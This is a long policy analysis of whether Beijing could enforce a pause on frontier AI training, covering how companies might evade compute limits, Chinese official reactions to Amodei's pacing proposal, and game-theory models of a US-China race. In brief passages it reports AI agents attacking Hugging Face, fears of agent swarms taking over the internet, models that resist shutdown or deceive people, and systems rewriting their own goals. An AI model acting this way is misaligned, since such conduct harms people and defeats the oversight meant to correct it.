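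Local governments could shield a company by warning it of inspections or delaying them, as they did for polluting factories. According to Graylin and colleagues, regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. A successful AI lab helps with at least the first three. Governments are also seeking shares in AI start-ups, and DeepSeek is now partly state-owned. Local protection should still be a smaller problem with AI than it was with steel or bitcoin, because the main developers are in a handful of rich cities that Beijing watches closely. Central inspectors could visit all of them in a week. Poorer provinces with big data centres, such as Guizhou, may need more attention.

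In the third case, the company deceives everyone, including its own compliance staff. It trains several models below the limit, some of them on smuggled chips, and then merges them into a stronger one. The company's review board sees only small, legal projects and certifies them. Merging is difficult because the abilities of separately trained models do not simply add up, and the merged model usually needs more training as a whole. The total computing is still large, though the company can spread it over several sites. Software that lets different makes of chip work on the same training run would make it easier for the company to use whatever chips it had. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* describes such software as a Chinese workaround for American chip controls.

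A company's own staff are unlikely to stop it from evading a halt. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and already find those rules burdensome. Chinese technology companies have also evaded rules when competition was fierce. Pinduoduo, an online retailer, put code in its shopping app that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. No internal check seems to have prevented this.

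China's civil nuclear industry suggests that regulators do not have to be independent to be effective. Its regulators are part of ministries that the Party controls, yet the industry has a good safety record and the regulators work with international inspectors. But they also have technical staff and clear standards, and a reactor is much easier to define than a frontier model.

### Could Party committees do the job?

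The Party committees inside AI companies already pass on instructions from above, so Beijing could use them to send safety rules to engineers without a new law or agency. Senior managers often sit on these committees. They know about large projects long before an inspector would, and they have Party careers to protect as well as salaries.

But the senior managers on the committee may be the people who want the training run. A Party committee in a private company also usually answers to the local Party organisation, so in Hangzhou it might report to the same officials who were protecting the company. And Party committees pursue the Party's current goals, which for AI companies have mostly been faster growth and less dependence on foreign technology.

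The committees would be more useful for passing on orders and warnings than for inspecting. Beijing could improve them by having those at the main developers report directly to the CAC in Beijing on this one subject, and by giving each at least one outside engineer with access to the job records, though that engineer would then do most of the inspecting.

### Military and state laboratories

A halt on companies might not apply to the military. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, not the civilian government, so the CAC could not inspect its computers without the leadership's backing. There is almost no public information about military AI. ChinaTalk assumed that five state and military-linked organisations train large models, but said it was least confident in its figure for government and military use.

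Organisations with ties to China's military can get good chips. One university with close military ties bought Nvidia H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist, according to The Business Times. No public evidence suggests that any military laboratory is near the frontier, and most of the best engineers work for private companies. But if a halt left those engineers idle, a state laboratory could recruit them and borrow their employers' chips. Exempting state laboratories would move frontier development out of sight and give other countries good reason to call the halt a fake.

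### Open weights and cheap progress

Beijing cannot take back models that Chinese companies have already published. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Improving a model this way may need only a few chips.

Jin and colleagues compared official open-weight models with versions that other people had fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller set of examples. In every size class, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. People could therefore keep improving Chinese models during a halt on large training runs.

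However, the advantage shrank as models got bigger. Jin and colleagues suggest that developers have already brought large models close to the limit of what they can do. Volunteers with a few chips are therefore unlikely to turn a large model such as Kimi K3 into something like a next-generation frontier model, although a company with several thousand chips might get some of the way.

Other kinds of progress also need little computing. A developer can give a model better tools, let it spend longer on each problem, or have many copies of it divide up a task. These changes can make an existing model much more useful without any training. Officials could order companies to stop releasing new weights so that a ban could still be enforced on future models. To stop improvements to existing models, they would have to regulate what thousands of companies and universities do with ordinary computers,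 a far more intrusive policy than a pause.

### A halt of months

Beijing could very likely stop nearly all frontier training by Chinese companies for three to six months. It could put inspectors in about half a dozen developers and their largest data centres, demand a list of their foreign contracts, and withhold new chips from any company that refused. Developers have waited for regulators before. In 2023, they delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its generative AI rules, according to Channel NewsAsia's version of *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, although they could keep training in the meantime.

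The length of training runs would help inspectors. A company that started the training run in the worked example on the first day of a three-month halt, using 30,000 chips, would still be training when the halt ended. A smaller run could finish sooner but would probably yield a smaller gain, and training methods would not improve enough in three months to change these estimates much. Frontier training would be most likely to continue in foreign data centres and at any laboratory the leadership exempted.

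### A halt of years

The same system would become less effective over several years. If the computing needed for a given capability halved each year, 3,750 chips could do after three years what 30,000 do now. Even with today's supply of chips, that would raise the maximum number of such clusters in China from 60 to nearly 500, and Chinese factories would keep adding chips. Beijing would have to keep lowering the limit, which would subject more universities and ordinary businesses to it and give more officials a reason to ask for exceptions.

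Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and DeepSeek make no profit and need to release new models regularly to raise funds, according to Hindustan Times. A long halt could bankrupt some of them or force them to sell themselves to Alibaba or Tencent. The state would then have fewer companies to monitor, but it would have to either accept the losses or pay laboratories to do something else.

Beijing could still prevent the largest training runs for as long as they need clusters of 100,000 chips, which are conspicuous. It could also slow progress considerably by controlling who gets chips. But Chinese models would keep slowly improving through better methods, modified open models and runs just under the limit. After two or three years, the pause would probably have become a slowdown, even if the leadership remained committed to it.

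## What have Chinese leaders and researchers said about slowing down?

Chinese leaders often warn that people could lose control of AI, but none is known to have called for slower development. On September 14, 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls to slow down as fearmongering, and the next day he urged countries to keep AI from "getting out of control". Beijing seems to think monitoring and regulation can keep AI under control while companies continue to develop it.

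### Warnings before September

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, collects many of the official warnings. MIRI is an American research group that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos that reckless competition between countries could make AI a "gray rhino", a term for an obvious but ignored danger.

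The warnings became more frequent in 2026. In June, Premier Li Qiang told a business conference in Dalian that the risks of losing control of technology were increasingly prominent and that governance that failed to keep pace could have serious consequences, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*.

Xi Jinping went further in a July 17 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the official English text, which MIRI quotes, he said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Two months later, TC260 put the same four measures into its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, so the speech affected official guidance.

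None of the four measures limits how fast companies may develop AI. Li's wording also implies that governance should speed up to match the technology, while American supporters of pacing want the technology to slow down so that safety work can catch up.

Xi also used the conference to promote China as a leader in AI governance. China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, according to *Adapting to Change, Acting by Circumstances* (2026) in the state magazine Beijing Review. The article also says that China gives innovation and security equal importance and objects to countries using national security as a blanket reason to refuse cooperation on AI, which is presumably aimed at American chip controls.

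### Amodei's proposal

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. His first reason, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. His second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

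He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they can check its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

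Companies would keep training models throughout. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Amodei also urged the US government to block sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China, and to act against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He also wanted action against distillation and the theft of model weights. He expected these measures to slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years (Exame, 2026). He acknowledged that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, so he was in effect asking Beijing to help later with a plan that would first hold Chinese companies back.

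Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump opposed it. He called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Beijing therefore had no official American offer to respond to.

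### China's replies

Chinese engineers were among the first to object to a general pause. Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team, posted on X on September 11, the day before Amodei's essay, when people were already discussing the idea. He argued that market leaders could withstand a pause, but that it would keep companies still catching up from reaching the frontier.

Two more engineers posted on September 13, according to Exame. Lin Junyang, who used to lead research on Qwen at Alibaba, complained that Americans were telling Chinese developers to slow down just as they tried to speed up. Ronny He of MiniMax asked why Americans always got to set the rules and then change them. All three were giving personal opinions, and since China blocks X, Zhang and Lin were mainly addressing foreigners. The heads of China's technology companies stayed much quieter, according to *La grande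 peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026).

Global Times, a nationalist state tabloid, also criticized the essay the same day, calling it a Cold War playbook aimed at China, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026). Alberto attributes the phrase to Xi himself, apparently by mistake. The difference matters because a tabloid commentary commits the government to much less than a statement by Xi would.

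The ministries replied on September 14. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. According to Global Times, the commerce ministry said the essay showed once again that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Stan points out that the ministry was treating an executive's personal essay as White House policy.

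China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, published an editorial that day calling the executives' statements a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It said a global safety framework that excluded China was "not quite global", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*. But it also said China and the United States should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone, and it welcomed the planned talks on AI safety. TC260 published its framework the same day and warned in it about recursive self-improvement, which was also Amodei's first concern.

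Guo was more conciliatory on September 15. He called for stronger safeguards, said no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and backed a leading role for the United Nations.

A day later, Global Times carried a report in which Chinese commentators said that Americans who wanted a slowdown and Americans who opposed one were both trying to contain China. By that reasoning, no American position could count as evidence of good faith, so the argument is little evidence of Amodei's motives. One of the commentators, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, also made a more testable claim, predicting that "no company will actually slow down" (Qi 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). By the end of November, Amodei and Altman had both said that their companies had slowed down.

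The official replies mostly attacked the motives behind the proposal and the restrictions on China that came with it. They left open whether Beijing would reject a slowdown that applied equally to both countries, without new chip controls. Chinese leaders have not suggested one, though they have had many opportunities, including Xi's speech in July.

### The spy chief's essay

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long essay on AI in the CAC's magazine on September 13. It does not mention the American calls for a slowdown, and there is no sign that Beijing timed it as a response, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

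Chen listed six main risks: political subversion, cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls, the use of algorithms in governing society, and military uses of AI. His first concern was that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale. Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă* reports that Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, gave the example of a deepfake in which Xi seems to make an announcement he never made.

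When discussing cyberattacks, Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of rapidly growing capabilities. He did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026).

None of Chen's six headings covers an AI system escaping human control, although the CAC treated that as a core risk in its framework a day later. The two agencies have different jobs, so each may have written about the dangers it knows best.

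Chen also wants China to develop AI quickly. In Cowhig's translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls AI a strategic industry, with innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement". According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), his proposals include a platform for monitoring AI risks, stronger security reviews, and faster work on laws covering AI research, development, application and oversight.

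A law on research and development could matter a lot for a pause, because China's current rules mostly apply when a company releases a model. But Chen proposed no limit on model capabilities, and he asked for more research into chips and the basic principles of AI.

### The *Qiushi* article

The strongest warning in a Party publication came on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Communist Party's Central Committee. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article described an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers understand the term, 智能爆发, more loosely as a burst of intelligence.

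Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the *Qiushi* article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. *Qiushi* is a Party journal written mainly for officials, so the article is harder to dismiss as diplomacy than a speech to foreigners, and officials who worry about human extinction can now cite it.

However, the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may treat it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. If Xi or another senior leader repeated its language, that would be better evidence of a policy change.

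### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. After the first, in Beijing in May, China said the two leaders had agreed to hold talks between their governments. The White House did not confirm any new dialogue at the time, according to a think tank analysis cited in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

During Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, the Chinese and US leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. Before the leaders met, economic officials from both countries discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

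The White House fact sheet calls the US-China AI communication channel the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The name does not mean that the two governments agreed to any limits on superintelligence.

Neither Xi nor Trump agreed to slow down AI development. Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said "they" wanted to stop American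 progress because the United States was so far ahead of China. Two weeks earlier, Chinese state media had made almost the opposite accusation.

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

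By early December, the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. The governments still need to agree on what counts as an AI incident. A working channel would help them respond to accidents but would not limit training.

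### The Hong Kong forum

The argument about slowing down resumed on November 30, when Amodei and Altman published new essays. Both said their companies had slowed internal work in recent months. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he still wanted chip controls on China.

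Two days later, at a forum in Hong Kong, senior Chinese experts rejected the idea of slowing down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. Gao lectured the Politburo, the Party's top leaders, on AI in 2018. He said regulators should not hold back AI because of "one concern or another" and should concentrate on making systems trustworthy.

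But Gao would make an exception and restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Depending on how officials interpreted this restriction, it might cover some projects Chinese companies are already pursuing. Zhipu said in September that it would spend 60% of a new $5 billion investment on its next model and on a "fully self-training" system, according to Exame.

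Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and urged mandatory reporting of incidents. But regulators must approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, so the comparison could also support much stricter controls on AI.

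The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it. This is a problem for Gao's approach, because regulators who restrict only systems that can rewrite their own goals may act too late if nobody can tell beforehand which systems those are.

### Scientists who fear catastrophe

Some prominent Chinese scientists take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and told the UN Security Council that year that AI could cause human extinction. According to CBS News, he wrote in a recent research paper that this and other catastrophic risks were "growing by the day".

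Andrew Yao, China's most famous computer scientist and a Turing Award winner, has warned of existential risks and said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. MIRI says Xue Lan shares the concern about deadly superhuman AI, but it quotes him making a milder complaint, that international agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be.

All three help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Xue also chaired the expert committee that wrote China's AI governance principles in 2019, and Xi sent Yao a publicised letter of praise in 2024. They clearly have access to policymakers, and their concerns now appear in official documents, although it is hard to tell whether that is because of their influence.

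Calls to slow down have had no visible effect on the pace of development. Zeng's support for a pause in 2023 did not change Chinese policy, but it does not seem to have damaged his career, which suggests the subject is open for discussion. Advisers such as Gao have similar access and give the opposite advice.

Chinese experts who worry about extinction may still distrust American proposals. Xiao Qian, another Tsinghua scholar, called in 2025 for the United States and China to rebuild trust and address AI's existential risks together. But when Global Times asked about Amodei's essay, Xiao pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

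### Why there is little public pressure

No large public movement in China is asking the government to slow AI down, partly because people like the technology. In a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, 69% of respondents in China said the benefits of AI outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States.

Repression is also an important reason, according to *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026). Under Xi, the authorities have shut down independent campaign groups, jailed human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. Censors remove articles that conflict with state goals for AI. When the law professor Lao Dongyan criticised plans for a national digital identity system, they deleted her posts and suspended her account.

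People can still complain about scams or lost jobs, and the government sometimes responds. But they have few ways to organise, and company founders have learned from cases such as Jack Ma's and Manus's to leave the big questions to the state.

As a result, Chinese leaders face little public pressure to order a pause, but they would also face less open opposition to one than an American president would. Wang expects Beijing to bring a more unified position to negotiations for the same reason. That position would not necessarily reflect what people in China think.

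### Policy, commentary and opinion

These statements carry very different weight. None is law, and the clearest official rejections of a slowdown were responses to an American executive.

| Statement | Status | Position on a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech, July | Policy direction from the top leader | Asks for safeguards, not a slowdown |
| Ministry replies, September | Official position on Amodei's proposal | Criticise it |
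| Framework 3.0, September | Official guidance without legal force | Does not propose one |
| Chen Yixin's essay, September | A minister's signed article | Does not mention one |
| *Qiushi* article, November | Authoritative Party commentary | Does not call for one |
| China Daily and Global Times, September | State media commentary | Call it an attempt to contain China |
| Gao Wen and Gong Ke, December | Opinions of senior experts | Reject it |
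| Yi Zeng, 2023 | One scientist's opinion | Signed a call for a pause |
| Posts by engineers, September | Personal opinions | Reject it |

### Does Beijing mean it?

As MIRI says, the official warnings in its memo show that China wants to coordinate on the dangers of AI. But almost every Chinese official in the memo asks for rules, cooperation or a UN role, not for less AI. MIRI also compiled the memo in July, before Beijing had to respond to a prominent proposal for a slowdown.

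Concordia AI is hopeful about cooperation but not about a joint slowdown. Kwan Yee Ng, its head of international governance, told CBS News that a coordinated slowdown or a grand agreement "might not be the right frame" for engaging Chinese companies and officials. Ng instead suggested sharing cybersecurity advice, jointly keeping AI from terrorists, and opening technical talks between lower-level officials. Sheehan similarly proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces AI risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does.

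The sceptics think Beijing's idea of safety is mainly about political control. Wang says "AI safety" in China centres on protecting the regime and its ideology. According to Digi24, Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, argues that Beijing treats safety talks as a contest with an adversary and will not trade its political security for an international agreement.

At least some people in the party-state probably fear losing control of AI. Censorship does not explain why *Qiushi* would warn officials about threats to human survival, or why TC260 would describe models that resist shutdown. Diplomacy doesn't explain it well either, since both were writing largely for a Chinese audience. But Chen's essay and the content tests in China's filing system support the sceptics' view of China's priorities.

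They may still disagree with Amodei about the remedy. American officials such as Bessent also say that AI companies must be accountable while insisting on staying ahead of China, so this combination of views is not unique to Beijing. The best evidence that Chinese leaders were willing to slow down would be a decision that held back a Chinese company, such as an order to Zhipu to delay its self-training system, but no such order is publicly known.

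## How does fear of falling behind change the incentive to pause?

Fear of falling behind gives China and the United States a strong reason not to pause alone. It doesn't rule out a joint pause, but each country would need to be surer that the other would pause too before agreeing to one. A simple two-player game shows why.

### A two-country game

Each government decides whether to race, by letting its companies train ever more capable models, or to pause. Leaving danger aside for now, suppose the results are worth this much to the government that is choosing:

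| | The other country races | The other country pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 5 | 8 |
| Pause | 1 | 4 |

These numbers are only an illustration. A country does best if it races alone, because it gains a big lead, and worst if it pauses alone. If both countries race, they do slightly better than if both pause, because they get the benefits of better AI.

Now suppose racing might end in a catastrophe, such as loss of control or a war, that would cost each country 20 points. Suppose also that one racer creates as much danger as two. If the chance of catastrophe is p, each country loses 20p on average whenever anyone races:

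| Chance of catastrophe | Both race | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.6 | 4 | 7.6 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 3 | 4 | 6 | −1 |
| 30% | −1 | 4 | 2 | −5 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a joint race when 4 > 5 − 20p, which means p is above 5%. But a country that expects its rival to pause still does better by racing when 8 − 20p > 4, which means p is below 20%. When p is between 5% and 20%, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races even though both would be better off if neither did.

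Above 20%, a country no longer gains by racing while its rival pauses. The game becomes a stag hunt, named after a scenario in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. A joint pause is stable if each country trusts the other to keep it, but a joint race is also stable, so the countries could still get stuck racing.

In this game, a country never gains by pausing alone. If its rival races, it gets 5 − 20p by racing and 1 − 20p by pausing, so pausing lowers its payoff by 4 points however great the danger. It gives up the benefits of better AI without becoming any safer. Chinese leaders may see their position this way. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that they worry less about Chinese labs, which they believe they have under control, than about an American lab rushing out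 a model that nobody can control. A pause in China alone would not reduce that risk.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives a similar threshold from different payoffs. It counts the present situation as zero, winning as a gain of W and catastrophe as a loss of D. A joint pause is then stable when the chance of catastrophe is above W/(W + D). The threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. No comparable figure from a Chinese leader is publicly known.

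*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who wants to race because superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race to be extremely dangerous, partly because a rival might start a war to prevent that advantage. It concludes that the United States and China face a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. This is convincing if leaders believe in both the military advantage and the danger. A leader who believes in the advantage but thinks engineers will keep control of the technology would still want to race.

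### How much trust a joint pause needs

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30%. If the other country pauses, pausing is worth 2 points more than racing (4 against 2). If the other country races, pausing is worth 4 points less (−5 against −1). A government should therefore pause only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

Suppose falling behind is more frightening, so that pausing alone is worth −3 instead of 1 before accounting for the danger. The 20% threshold doesn't change, because it depends on what a country gains by racing alone, not on what it loses by falling behind. But a government that wrongly trusts its rival to pause now loses 8 points instead of 4, so it needs to be 80% sure that its rival will pause too, up from 67%. Fear of falling behind therefore weakens the incentive to pause mainly by raising how sure a government must be of its rival.

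A mistaken belief about the rival can prevent a pause that both sides want. Suppose Beijing would keep an agreement, but Washington thinks there is only a 50% chance of that. With the chance of catastrophe still at 30% and the original payoffs, Washington's expected payoff is 0.5 points from racing and −0.5 from pausing. Washington races, Beijing notices and races too, and each ends up with −1 instead of the 4 it would have received if both had paused. Officials on each side could then cite the other's racing as proof that they had been right about it.

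### Leaders, followers and firms

The United States is ahead, so the two countries would not really get equal payoffs. Suppose a joint race is worth 7 to the leader and 3 to the follower. What they think of a joint pause depends on what it does to the lead:

- If the pause lets the follower draw level, it might be worth 4 to each. The follower would then prefer a joint pause to a joint race at any level of danger, while the leader would prefer it only above 15%.
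- If the pause freezes the lead, it might be worth 6 to the leader and 2 to the follower. Both would prefer it to a joint race above 5%. But the leader would stop being tempted to race alone at 10%, and the follower only at 30%.

In the second case, with danger between 10% and 30%, American officials could sincerely offer a pause and expect to keep it, while Chinese officials would have good reason to break it.

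Assuming that one racer is as dangerous as two is probably too pessimistic, since a country with no rival close behind could spend more time on safety. If a lone racer created half as much danger as two, a country would still be tempted to race alone until the danger from both racing reached 40%. Above that, pausing would be better whatever the rival did.

Private companies make trust harder because there are more of them. Suppose each of China's six main developers is 90% likely to keep a voluntary pause, and that one cheat would ruin it. For any one developer, the chance that all five others will comply is only 59% (0.9⁵), which is less than the two-thirds it needed in the earlier example. A government that can punish cheats removes most of this problem within its borders. Beijing's power over its companies would also help the companies themselves, since each could stop without wondering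 whether the others had.

### What a race does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would sacrifice if nobody could pause. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team also has a level of enmity, e. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

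Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n teams. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

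With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. The table shows the chance of disaster in other cases with μ = 1, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
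| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability. When they know everyone's capability, the leader can see how much safety it can maintain without losing its lead. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, the level of enmity, so it takes more risk when its lead is narrow.

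AI companies publish test scores for their models and outsiders rank them, so the last column is probably closest to the present situation. If so, the narrow gap between American and Chinese models is a source of danger, and exaggerating China's progress could also be harmful. For example, with full enmity, a leader ahead by 0.6 that thinks its lead is only 0.2 will choose a safety level of 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 80%.

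This seems to support Amodei's wish for a longer American lead. But capabilities in the model are fixed, so a team that falls behind can't respond by spending more. China could spend more, and a policy of widening the gap might also increase enmity.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let countries choose how fast to go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The first country to build it gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is less than half. If anyone accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the extra danger. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when:

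(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the left side is 2.4. Both countries could then hold to the slower pace if the danger caused each of them a loss of more than 2.4.

Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which the countries choose again each round and AGI might arrive in any of them. In this version, a country's gain from accelerating, after subtracting the danger, is weighted by the odds that AGI arrives in the current round. Those odds are 1 to 9 if the chance is 10% and 1 to 1 if it is 50%, so the gain counts nine times as much in the second case. A slower pace is therefore easier to agree on while AGI still seems distant, which is also when leaders are least likely to take the danger seriously.

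### What China would give up

AI features heavily in China's economic plans. Wang points out that a 2017 national plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025, the cabinet published its AI Plus plan, which calls for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods and government. Officials hope AI will raise productivity in an economy that has lost much of the growth property once provided.

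A pause on training frontier models would not directly prevent China from meeting these goals, because factories and hospitals could still adopt existing models. Some businesses may be waiting for more reliable agents, and a long pause would disappoint them. But a six-month pause would probably cost the economy much less than the tutoring ban did.

The political damage could be greater. Chinese schools teach that foreign powers could defeat and humiliate the country after 1840 because it had fallen behind in technology. A common saying, 落后就要挨打, means roughly that those who fall behind get beaten. The Party claims credit for ending this weakness, so accepting second place in AI would be embarrassing as well as risky. In 2018, Xi Jinping described AI as a strategic means of taking the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive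 opportunity and win the advantage" (Johnson, 2025, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*).

American chip controls make this fear more reasonable. According to The Wire China, the Biden administration reportedly introduced them partly to secure a lead over China in AGI. If both countries stopped training but the controls stayed in place, American companies could keep filling data centres with chips that Chinese companies can't buy. When the pause ended, they could start much larger training runs than before. To Beijing, such a pause would look like the frozen lead in the game, or worse, because the American lead in computing power would keep growing.

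### Does Beijing expect to catch up anyway?

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese leaders are much less afraid of losing a race to AGI than American leaders are. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. On this view, as reported by the Russian technology site iXBT, Beijing expects that even if the United States reaches AGI first, Chinese industry will quickly close the gap, as it did with smartphones and electric cars. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist in Hong Kong, made a similar comparison in January 2026, saying that the internet began in the United States but China soon caught up and took the lead in consumer apps such as WeChat.

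Chinese companies' behaviour partly fits this account. They are building frontier models, but they compete more on efficiency, winning users and putting AI into physical products, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, are exceptions who talk openly about AGI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that China increasingly competes to build products and attract developers, contests that can have several winners.

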